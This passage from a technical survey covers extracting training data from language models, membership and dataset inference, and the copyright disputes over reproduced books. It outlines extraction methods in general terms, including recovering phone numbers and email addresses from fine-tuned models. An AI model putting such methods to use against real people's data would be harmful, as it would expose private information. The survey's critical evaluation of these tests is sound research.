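The conditions favoured extraction because the fine-tuning set was small and the tester had the true opening of each text and the losses under both models. But a long opening may not be necessary. After two passes, one of the Llama models gave the next 50 tokens a probability above 0.1 for 13.6% of the texts when the prefix was only two tokens long. The team calculated these probabilities but didn't run the full extraction with short prefixes.

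The results also provide little evidence about fine-tuning with LoRA. Wang and Li fine-tuned a small Llama model with LoRA on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, and tried to extract the data. The fine-tuned model was more useful than the original, but its median similarity score in the extraction test was lower. This doesn't rule out extraction, because a few exactly reproduced records would barely change the median.

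### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap. The formula for repeated attempts still applies. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calculates p by multiplying the probability of each correct token at the step where the model fills it in.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for five passes over 10,000 texts. They then took 100-token snippets from the texts, hid half of each and had the model fill in the rest. After full fine-tuning, LLaDA recovered 0.18% of the snippets exactly when given the first 50 tokens, and 0.41% when given 25 tokens at each end. Dream recovered fewer. With LoRA, LLaDA's rates were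 higher, at 0.29% and 0.72%, so LoRA doesn't always reduce extraction.

These rates are far below the 60% for Llama-7B, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the type of model. Wang and Asokan used ten times as many texts, took snippets from anywhere in them and allowed one attempt instead of 20.

Wang and Asokan found much higher rates on Tülu 3, a set of instructions and responses. Given the instruction, LLaDA and Dream each reproduced about 10% of the responses exactly. Given the response, LLaDA recovered 3.4% of the instructions and Dream 1.8%. However, the test included only records whose instruction and response each had at most 100 tokens, and some short responses are easy to guess. Wang and Asokan don't report results for the untuned models or for unseen records on this dataset, which would show how many responses the models could guess without training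 on them.

The experiment on personal details tested models both before and after fine-tuning. The models received Enron emails with only an email address or phone number hidden. Before fine-tuning on the emails, LLaDA recovered 1.4% of the addresses and 0.3% of the phone numbers. Afterwards, it recovered 40.5% and 28.9%.

Wang and Asokan conclude that the model had memorised these details. That is likely for many of the phone numbers, which are hard to guess. It is less clear for the email addresses, because a model that has learned how a company forms its addresses can construct one from a name elsewhere in the email. Testing the model on unseen emails from the same company would show whether it had memorised the addresses or constructed them.

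Llama-2-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model fine-tuned on the same emails, leaked even more, recovering 35.9% of the addresses by greedy decoding from the preceding text. The rate rose to about 50% when the team sampled 16 candidates and picked the one that best fitted the text on both sides.

### Matching meaning as well as wording

A response can closely follow a training record without matching it word for word. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this with OLMo 2 13B, whose developers published its training data. They prompted the model a million times with only the markers that open a user's turn, so that it wrote both a question and an answer. For each output, they used embeddings of the whole text to find the closest match in meaning among the 939,000 records of the model's supervised fine-tuning data.

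In one case, the output and the closest record had the same calculation and solution, but most of the multiple-choice options differed. The pair scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but 0.699 for similarity of wording, well below the usual 0.9 threshold for an approximate match. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine in ten of the records the model reproduces in this looser sense.

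That estimate depends on what counts as reproduction. They set the threshold for similarity in meaning at 0.95 after reading examples. Their main results don't show how often outputs score that high against similar records that the model never trained on. In a collection of 939,000 records, a new but ordinary maths problem may well closely resemble an existing one. The scores also fall in a narrow range. Outputs that began from a plain start-of-document marker had an average best score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 for outputs that began with the user's turn.

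Using this method, Barbero and colleagues also found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning to solve maths problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions. The probability of generating some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵ after training. They didn't measure the change for similar questions outside the training set, so part of the rise may come from general practice with maths problems.

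OLMo 2 was much more likely to reproduce fine-tuning records when similar texts had appeared in earlier training stages. A match with a fine-tuning record therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the text from that record.

### Which stage did the text come from?

A fine-tuned model can recite text it learned in pretraining, even if the fine-tuning data didn't contain that text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) showed this with Llama 3.1 405B in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Meta published both the pretrained model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The pretrained model reproduced large parts of several books, while the instruction-following version reproduced far less. After the team fine-tuned the instruction-following version on Haruki Murakami's novels, it again reproduced much of the other authors' books.

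So comparing the fine-tuned model with the model just before fine-tuning can be misleading. It would show a large output-similarity gap on those books, even though the fine-tuning data contained none of them. Instruction training had made the model less likely to reproduce the text but hadn't removed it from the weights.

A tester who has the pretrained model can check whether it already gives the passage a high probability, or fine-tune it on similar data without the passage. If the newly fine-tuned model also reproduces the passage, reproduction isn't evidence that the original fine-tuning data contained it. Pretraining can also be ruled out as the source if the text wasn't in the pretraining data. The texts in the *Pandora's White-Box* experiment came from a part of the Pile that Pythia's developers had held back from training. Pythia reproduced almost none of them after one pass, so the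 later extraction can be attributed to fine-tuning with some confidence.

When a model has gone through several rounds of fine-tuning, the text it reproduces may come from any of them. Wang and Asokan took a version of LLaDA fine-tuned on the Enron emails and fine-tuned it again on Tülu 3. The model then recovered fewer email addresses, but about as many phone numbers as before.

Text can also pass from one model to another. Barbero and colleagues trained a new model on about 930,000 outputs extracted from OLMo 2, and it did about as well as the original on most benchmarks. Developers often train models on the outputs of stronger ones, so a model could learn to reproduce records from a dataset that its developer never had.

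### The dispute over copied books

In a larger experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three leading models of 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data consisted of other works by the same author for 30 of the books, and only of Murakami's novels for the other 51. The models wrote 100 versions of each passage.

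Some outputs contained long exact copies, the longest more than 460 words. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, reproduced over 400 consecutive words of an essay by Joan Didion. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the books.

The best-known result is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. This figure measures coverage, the share of the book's words that fall within a run of at least five words shared with at least one output. A run can match any part of the book. Before counting a run, the program removes any five-word sequence that also appears in the prompt, and it drops the run if fewer than five words remain.

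In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the long copies as genuine extraction but considers the coverage figure invalid. Cooper finds it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text in leading models, but objects to how this experiment measured it for three reasons.

- **Short matches.** Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter ones can easily arise by chance. Here the models wrote about 100 times as much text as each book contains, and every five-word match counted. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with the passage it was based on.
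- **Summaries that give away the wording.** Each summary was about half as long as the passage and followed the same order. Cooper imagines one in which Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh. A model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised it. If the book contains the same eight words, they count as covered, because the prompt contained no five of them in a row.
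- **Missing negative controls.** Liu and colleagues didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended. Any coverage of such books would have to be a false positive.

Liu and colleagues ran one control in which they fine-tuned the models on computer-generated stories. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% before any fine-tuning to 19.4%, while its longest copied passage stayed at 18 words. They treat this as little extraction and argue that real novels work better because they reactivate what the model learned in pretraining. Cooper replies that if 19.4% coverage counts elsewhere as memorising a fifth of a book, it can't be negligible in a control. Fine-tuning on real novels may also just make a model better at turning summaries into literary prose.

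The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes some of the analyses that Cooper found missing, including a breakdown of coverage by match length. Matches of only five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered words when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on Murakami, and 89.8% in same-author fine-tuning. The table compares total coverage with coverage from matches of at least 50 words, a stricter threshold than usual. The two averages in the last column are calculated from the published shares.

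| Books and model | Coverage, matches of 5 or more words | Coverage, matches of 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|
| Average, fine-tuned on Murakami | 48.5% | about 2.7% |
| Average, fine-tuned on the same author | 35.2% | about 0.6% |
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |

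The models reproduced much of the text of a few very popular books in long passages. For the average book, long matches covered only a few per cent of the text or less. The headline measure greatly overstates what the experiment can prove.

To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, Liu and colleagues also compared each of 30 books with outputs that the models had written for unrelated books. The average coverage was 11.1%, so common phrases explain only part of the coverage. But the prompts for those outputs summarised other books, so this control doesn't measure how much coverage comes from wording revealed by a book's own summary.

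The summaries contained an average of 57% of a passage's proper nouns, but across passages, the overlap between summary and passage had almost no correlation with the longest exact match the model produced. This is further evidence that the long copies are genuine, but it doesn't settle the question for short matches, which make up most of the coverage. Books published after training remain the best test, and the current version doesn't include them.

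Even a long copy doesn't show where the developer got the text. Liu and colleagues argue that the models probably trained on complete pirated books, partly because about 90% of the copies longer than 150 words didn't appear in two large collections of web text, but that figure fell to about 13% when they ignored differences in case and punctuation. Of the 81 books, 80 were in at least one of two well-known pirate collections, but that doesn't prove that a developer used those copies.

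### Extraction as evidence in court

Cooper published the critique because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in copyright cases. More than 100 lawsuits over generative AI and copyright were pending in August 2026, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of them.)

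One of the most important copyright cases is the New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, which combines suits by the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. In November, Stein allowed outside groups and individuals to file 56 briefs.

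In such a case, the court can order the developer to disclose its training data, so the plaintiffs don't have to infer membership from a model's outputs. According to Lemley and Cooper, the defendants in the training cases concede that the data contained copies of the works and argue that the copying was fair use.

Outputs matter for other questions, including whether an output itself infringes copyright. In 2025, the New York court declined to dismiss claims that some of OpenAI's outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. Fair use also depends partly on whether outputs could replace the original in the market. Liu and colleagues argue that their outputs could. Cooper disagrees, because the fragments are scattered through other text, and nobody could write the summaries or put the pieces in order without the book. Cooper also estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost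 at least $11,500, about $140 per book.

Courts have differed on whether a model itself counts as a copy of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court decided that ChatGPT contained a copy of certain song lyrics, while a London court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion didn't contain copies of its training images. US courts haven't ruled on the question.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. The number of attempts and the amount of help in the prompt would then matter a great deal. Cooper and colleagues have extracted the whole first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B. That would be much stronger evidence of a copy than fragments that took 100 attempts per passage and a detailed summary of each.

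## Can the use of a whole dataset be detected when single records cannot?

A newspaper that suspects an AI company of using its articles usually cares about the whole archive rather than one article. Testing a whole dataset, called dataset inference, can be much easier than testing one record, because the tester can combine weak evidence from thousands of records. Single records remain difficult to test. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that covers several training stages and matches members with non-members on three properties, compared 18 membership tests, and the best had an AUC of 0.68.

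### Adding up weak signals

Suppose that training on a text raises its membership score by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. For a single text this is almost useless, since it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.514. But a tester can compare the mean score of n used texts with the mean score of n unused ones, and in a mean the chance differences between texts largely cancel out. With scores measured in standard deviations,

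standard error = √(2/n)

test statistic = (difference between the means) / (standard error).

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. The test statistic can be converted into a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

| Texts in each group | Standard error | Test statistic | p-value |
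|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 3.54 | 0.0002 |

The difference is undetectable with 100 texts, but with 10,000 it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a stronger trace takes far fewer texts. If training raised the scores by 0.5 standard deviations, 100 texts would give a test statistic of 3.54.

The same arithmetic applies to differences that have nothing to do with training. Suppose the model trained on neither group, but the suspect texts score 0.05 standard deviations higher because they are slightly more formulaic. With 10,000 texts in each group, the test statistic is again 3.54, and the tester wrongly concludes with high confidence that the developer trained on the suspect texts. Collecting more texts reduces the random error but not this bias.

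Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how much aggregation helps. For arXiv papers in the pretraining data of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.528 for single paragraphs, 0.697 for whole papers and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers. But aggregation needs some signal to start with. For code from GitHub, the AUC was 0.494 for paragraphs and only 0.497 for collections of 500 documents.

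The gains were larger after fine-tuning. Puerto and colleagues used LoRA to train a smaller Pythia model further on Wikipedia articles for four passes. The AUC was 0.577 for single paragraphs and 0.997 for collections of 500 articles. With a Phi-2 model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets, the AUC rose from 0.793 for one question to 0.993 for sets of 20. These figures are less certain than they look because the team drew its test collections repeatedly from a limited pool of documents, so many collections overlapped and weren't independent tests.

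### LLM Dataset Inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turned this idea into a procedure for settling disputes. It requires the suspect model's token probabilities, which the paper assumes that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain. The owner supplies two sets of texts: the suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a validation set, which the developer can't have seen. The procedure then has four steps:

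1. Split each set at random into part A and part B.
2. Run 52 membership tests on every text in both A parts. Many are variants of each other, and they include the loss, Min-K%, zlib and comparisons with reference models.
3. Use the A parts to fit a linear regression that combines the 52 scores into one number, with suspect texts labelled 0 and validation texts labelled 1.
4. Apply the regression to the B parts and run a t-test, which checks whether the suspect texts have a lower mean than the validation texts. A p-value below 0.1 counts as evidence that the developer used the suspect set.

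The regression combines 52 scores because no single test works on every kind of text. One test, which compares a text with versions containing synonyms, did well on philosophy papers but worse than guessing on medical abstracts. The split into A and B is just as important, because a regression with that many scores will nearly always find some way to separate two sets of texts, even if only by chance. A chance pattern in the A parts should disappear in the B parts.

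Maini and colleagues tested the procedure on Pythia models and 20 subsets of the Pile. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, it detected the training data of every subset. It gave no false positives when they compared two halves of the unused data. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets, and 1,000 for all.

The hard part is finding the validation set. It must come from the same distribution as the suspect set, meaning the two differ only by chance, and it must have stayed private. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts. But a rejected draft may be rougher than the published chapter, so the published version could be more predictable even to a model that never trained on it.

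### Replacing the unseen texts

Dataset inference can give false positives even when the suspect and validation texts come from a random split of one author's work. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran LLM Dataset Inference on a second group of posts, with a third group as the validation set. The model had not been trained on either group, but the test wrongly identified the second group as training data in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

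Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the posts' different topics, which gave the two groups slightly different vocabularies. Their sampling probably contributed too, because they took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and passages from the same post resemble each other. A thousand passages from 40 posts contain much less independent information than a thousand separate texts, but an ordinary t-test treats the passages as independent and underestimates the standard error. A publisher who cuts long articles into passages could make the same mistake.

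They solve this by generating the validation set. They cut the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and fine-tune a Llama 3 model on some of them. They then give this model the beginnings of the remaining snippets, and it generates new endings. The real endings become the suspect set, and the generated endings become the validation set. Paraphrases from GPT-4 worked badly because a small classifier could recognise them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. For the generated endings, its AUC was 0.522.

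Since some difference between human and generated text always remains, Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell the real endings from the generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses membership scores from the suspect model. They then use a t-test to check whether adding the scores helps, which it shouldn't do much if the developer didn't use the documents.

On the blog, the membership scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 for posts the model had trained on (p = 0.01), and from 0.538 to 0.539 for unseen posts (p = 0.13). The method also correctly classified both the used and the unused texts of 16 Pile subsets at a threshold of 0.05. However, four of the 16 unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used would have wrongly classified all four as training data.

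Other methods also avoid the need for a validation set. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) rewords the second half of each text and measures how the rewording changes its probability. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares a dataset with shuffled copies of itself. If the order of the records is arbitrary and the model never trained on the file, there is only a 1% chance that the model will assign the published order a higher probability than all 99 random orders. This gives a valid p-value without any outside texts. But the test works only if the model learned the published order, and training programs commonly shuffle the records.

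### Two groups of reference models

All these methods need token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that needs only the model's text output. They had found from their Dolly counts that close matches alone prove little, so they test whether the suspect model behaves more like models that trained on the dataset or models that didn't.

1. Choose several open models that never trained on the dataset. Zhou and colleagues used five, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The developers' own instruction-following versions form the untrained group. Fine-tuning the five base models on the dataset produces the trained group.
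2. Keep only the informative records. These are the ones where, for all five models, the trained version's answer is closer to the dataset's response than the untrained version's answer is, by a margin of 30% in BERTScore.
3. Give the suspect model the instruction from each of these records, three times. Count the record as positive if one of the answers is closer to the trained version's answer than to the untrained version's, by the same margin, for all five models.
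4. Conclude that the developer used the dataset if more than half of the records are positive.

The method fails without the selection in step 2. Most records hardly changed the reference models' answers, and when Zhou and colleagues used all the records, the method classified every suspect model as not trained on the dataset, including those that had been.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four instruction datasets (Dolly, Alpaca, SlimOrca and OpenHermes-2.5). In the easier setting, the non-members were models from Hugging Face that had been trained on unrelated data. In the harder setting, they split each dataset in half, removed near-copies and fine-tuned the non-members on the half not under suspicion, so these models had learned the dataset's style but not the records in question. As a baseline, they used DPDLLM, a text-only test for single records, which they adapted to whole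 datasets by taking a vote across the results for individual records.

| Suspect models | Number | Correct, reference models | Correct, DPDLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the dataset | 80 | 80 | 44 |
| Trained on unrelated data | 80 | 80 | 39 |
| Trained on the other half, same architecture as a reference model | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Trained on the other half, different architecture | 80 | 75 | 54 |

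The method made no mistakes in the easier setting, where the baseline did little better than chance. That setting makes detection fairly easy because the two reference groups differ in style as well as in exposure to the records. The trained group has learned the dataset's typical length and tone, while the untrained group has the developers' house styles. The harder setting is a better test, and the method still judged 95 of 100 models correctly. In all five errors, it wrongly flagged a model as trained on the dataset when the model's architecture was unlike those of the reference models. This is a concern for commercial models, whose architecture is often secret.

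Adding a second reference model for each architecture corrected two of the five errors, and adding two more architectures corrected another. But every extra reference model makes it harder for a record to count as informative. With 14 pairs of models, often fewer than 50 such records remained, so a few random changes could reverse the verdict.

The method also becomes less sensitive when the developer used only part of the dataset. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on a random 75% of each dataset, the method missed one on SlimOrca and one on OpenHermes. With 50%, it missed at least one model on each of the four datasets, including three of ten on SlimOrca and three of ten on OpenHermes. Rewording the suspect model's answers with GPT-4o didn't help it escape detection, presumably because BERTScore compares meaning.

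*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) shows a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses for another text-only method. In one test on subsets of the Pile, the method raised no false alarms but missed 31.8% of the subsets the model had trained on.

### Adding an example to the prompt

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC (contamination detection via context), a method that uses token probabilities but needs neither a validation set nor reference models. It is designed to detect benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the questions later used to evaluate it, so the model's score may reflect memory more than ability.

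For each record, the tester measures the average log-probability of its tokens, first alone and then with another record from the same dataset in front of it. The score is

CoDeC score = (records that the added example made less probable) / (all records).

The reasoning resembles that of ICP-MIA. The example helps most when the dataset's format and vocabulary are new to the model. If the model trained on the dataset, the example may even disturb what the model has memorised. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%.

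Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999. But the seen and unseen datasets were entirely different collections, so this doesn't show that CoDeC can separate used from unused records of the same dataset. Another experiment suggests that it can't. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, CoDeC scores were also high for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. CoDeC measures how familiar a model is with a kind of text, and they say that high scores don't prove a dataset was in the training data.

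### An audit of 335 verdicts

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (June 2026) tested LLM Dataset Inference, the synthetic-text method and CoDeC under conditions closer to a real investigation. They used 25 models whose training data was known well enough to check the verdicts. Of the 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive CoDeC scores as failures. The table gives correct verdicts out of the total. The last two rows cover specialised fine-tuning data, on which Zarzecki and colleagues didn't run the synthetic-text method.

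| Task | LLM Dataset Inference | Synthetic text | CoDeC | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile subsets, 2,000 texts each | 28/32 | 12/32 | 16/32 | 56/96 (58%) |
| Benchmarks, OLMo 2 models | 12/18 | 13/15 | 9/18 | 34/51 (67%) |
| Medical exam questions | 18/28 | – | 11/28 | 29/56 (52%) |
| Polish fine-tuning data | 47/66 | – | 35/66 | 82/132 (62%) |
| Total | 105/144 (73%) | 25/47 (53%) | 71/144 (49%) | 201/335 (60%) |

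The overall result is worse than it looks because most of the sets tested were ones the model hadn't trained on. A method that always answered "not used" would have been right 220 times. On OLMo 2, for example, the synthetic-text method gave 13 correct verdicts, but 12 of them were for unused sets. It detected only one of the three training sets.

On the Pile, where the used and unused texts came from a random split, LLM Dataset Inference missed only the web pages from Common Crawl and raised no false alarms.

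The procedure failed when Zarzecki and colleagues used a benchmark's test questions as the validation set for its training questions, as an outside auditor would probably do. OLMo 2's developers had used the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but not those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The procedure flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks as used, for all three model sizes, probably because a benchmark's training and test questions differ in difficulty or style. It gave the same result whether or not the developers had used the data, so its correct result on GSM8K is weak evidence too.

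The 11 Polish models in the audit, all from the PLLuM family, provide an even clearer case. Five were base models that had not yet been trained on any of the fine-tuning data, but LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training portion of the alignment data (examples of preferred answers) in all 11. The base models can't have memorised that data, so the procedure must have detected a difference between the training and test portions.

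LLM Dataset Inference mostly failed to detect the other Polish fine-tuning data. Six models had each trained on two sets of instructions, one written by hand and one produced automatically, and the method detected only one of these 12 cases. On the seven medical models, it detected the training questions of the MedMCQA exam dataset for four models and those of another exam dataset, MedQA, for none. It raised no false alarms on the medical test questions.

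These misses are surprising because fine-tuning usually leaves a stronger trace than pretraining. Small datasets may be part of the reason, since the Polish instruction sets had only about 1,150 and 1,600 examples for comparison. The audit also used a reduced version of the procedure, with four membership scores instead of 52 and a regression trained on 250 texts from each set. The full version might have detected more, but it is less likely to have avoided the false alarms, because extra scores don't remove the differences between two sets of questions.

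The synthetic-text method failed on the Pile for a different reason. With only 2,000 texts per subset, the generator wrote unconvincing endings. The text-only classifier recognised them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, so the membership scores could add little. The method detected none of the training sets and falsely flagged the unused Hacker News posts for all four models. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly the full subsets, the text-only classifier's AUC fell to between about 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Benchmarks and small fine-tuning sets rarely contain enough text to train such a generator.

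CoDeC gave nearly identical scores to used and unused texts from the same source. On the Pile, it flagged every set as used, so it was right exactly half the time. Its scores also fell as models grew. All three OLMo 2 models had been trained on the GSM8K training questions, but the score was 86% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 56% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for the 13-billion-parameter model. By the usual guide values, CoDeC would have wrongly classed the two larger models as not trained on these questions. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it only to compare many models on the same dataset and look for outliers.

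Zarzecki and colleagues also applied LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, whose training data is largely undisclosed. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag on GSM8K, and its CoDeC scores were consistently lower. They infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on the GSM8K training questions. All the models were tested on the same questions, so a difference between the training and test questions alone wouldn't explain the contrast between families. But the families also differ in their other training data, and both methods had failed to detect known training data elsewhere in the audit.

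## When does a gap appear although the data was never used?

A model's outputs can match some texts more closely than others even if its developer trained on none of them. In the 2026 audit, for example, a test flagged alignment data that the Polish base models had not yet trained on. The usual causes are differences in date or topic, copies and quotations elsewhere in the training data, predictable answers, shared templates, and text that came from the same model.

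### Differences in date and topic

Language models write more accurately about events that many of their training texts cover. A model with training data up to 2023 may therefore produce text more similar to an article about a 2014 election than to one about a 2024 election, even if it trained on neither article.

Two experiments on Wikipedia text in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* suggest how large this effect can be. In WikiMIA-24, the members are articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after 1 March 2024. WikiMIA-2024 Hard uses two versions of the same article summaries, counting the version from the end of 2016 as the member and a version from 2024 or later as the non-member. The table shows the AUC of the coverage measure.

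| Model | Articles split by date | Versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a test that seemed to work well became little better than guessing. Distribution shift may not explain the whole fall, because the same-article test is also harder. The two versions overlap, so a model that memorised the old one will also match much of the new one. The labels are also less reliable, because a 2024 version can contain sentences that editors added in 2019, and GPT-4o may well have trained on those. For LLaMA-65B, the coverage AUC didn't fall, although the AUC of the plain loss test fell from 0.74 to 0.57.

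Leaving the model out measures the effect of date more directly. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built simple "blind" classifiers that look only at the texts and never query a model. These can't detect memorisation, so they should do no better than guessing. Yet the classifiers beat the best published membership test on all eight evaluation datasets in the paper. The table shows four of the eight.

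| Dataset | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, one month before and after a cut-off | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of the classifiers were very crude. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a passage was before 2023 identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, which was better than any published test. On another dataset, made up of scientific papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.

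*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reported the same finding in the same week. Its classifier, which only counts words, had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, and the words it relied on most were years. Duan and colleagues had warned about date differences earlier that year. Together, these papers undermined the evidence for at least ten new membership tests, because good results on such datasets could come entirely from differences between the texts.

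Choosing texts from just before and just after a model's cut-off date helps. For scientific papers, this reduced the AUC of the word-counting classifier from 0.69 to 0.53. But texts written only a month apart can still differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline.

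The problem also affects tests of fine-tuned models. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Even, Berenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model on some of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The plain loss test distinguished these titles from unused Biden-era titles with an AUC of about 0.6. When the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, the AUC was above 0.95. The model and the members were the same in both cases, so most of the apparent success came from differences in language between the two administrations.

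Even and colleagues then corrected the comparison by giving more weight to the non-members that most resembled members. They used a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a text with the features of x belongs to the member group. Each non-member then gets the weight

weight = π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

A non-member with a π of 0.8 counts as four texts, and one with a π of 0.2 counts as a quarter of a text. With these weights, the comparison with Trump-era titles also gave an AUC of about 0.6.

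The correction works only if every kind of text among the members also occurs among the non-members. A non-member with a π of 0.999 would have a weight of 999, so a few such texts could decide the result. On WikiMIA, words alone separate the groups almost perfectly, so the groups hardly overlap. The weights also can't correct for differences that the classifier doesn't detect.

### Have newer benchmarks fixed the problem?

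*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that developers shuffle the training data before training begins. It tests a partly trained model, using texts the model has already trained on as members and texts from later in training as non-members. On Pythia's data, blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so the two groups were well matched. Six published membership tests did no better, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

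*OLMo-Detect* matches members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality. Blind classifiers had AUCs within 0.02 of 0.5 on all nine kinds of data. Leaving the groups unmatched in a second version of the benchmark changed the AUCs of membership tests by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the AUC of the perplexity test by 0.29 but lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. A distribution shift can therefore also hide real evidence of training.

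Fine-tuning experiments can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which records to train on and which to hold out. When Chen and colleagues evaluated the window-based test WBC, they included a word-counting classifier as a check. Its AUC was 0.493, close to chance, so WBC's results on that data can't come from an obvious difference in vocabulary.

Flawed benchmarks are still in use. In 2026, Niu and colleagues tested WPMIA on two that separate members from non-members by date. Their third benchmark, MIMIR, starts from the Pile's own random split, but they used a version that excludes non-members sharing many seven-word sequences with the training data. Meeus and colleagues had found that this filtering makes members and non-members easier to tell apart. Their word-counting classifier had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.86 on the six subsets they checked.

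### Copies and quotations elsewhere

Duan and colleagues had a good reason to filter MIMIR. They found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's unused Wikipedia articles also appeared in its training data. The figure was 76.9% for GitHub code. Meeus and colleagues suggest that such partly seen texts may act as "quasi-members".

The model may have memorised the words from another source. A model can learn a famous line from a novel by training on reviews that quote it, and a news agency's report may appear on hundreds of websites. If the training data contained a near-copy of the whole text, the text counts as a member under the definition in the first section, but that doesn't show that the developer used the owner's file or broke into the owner's archive.

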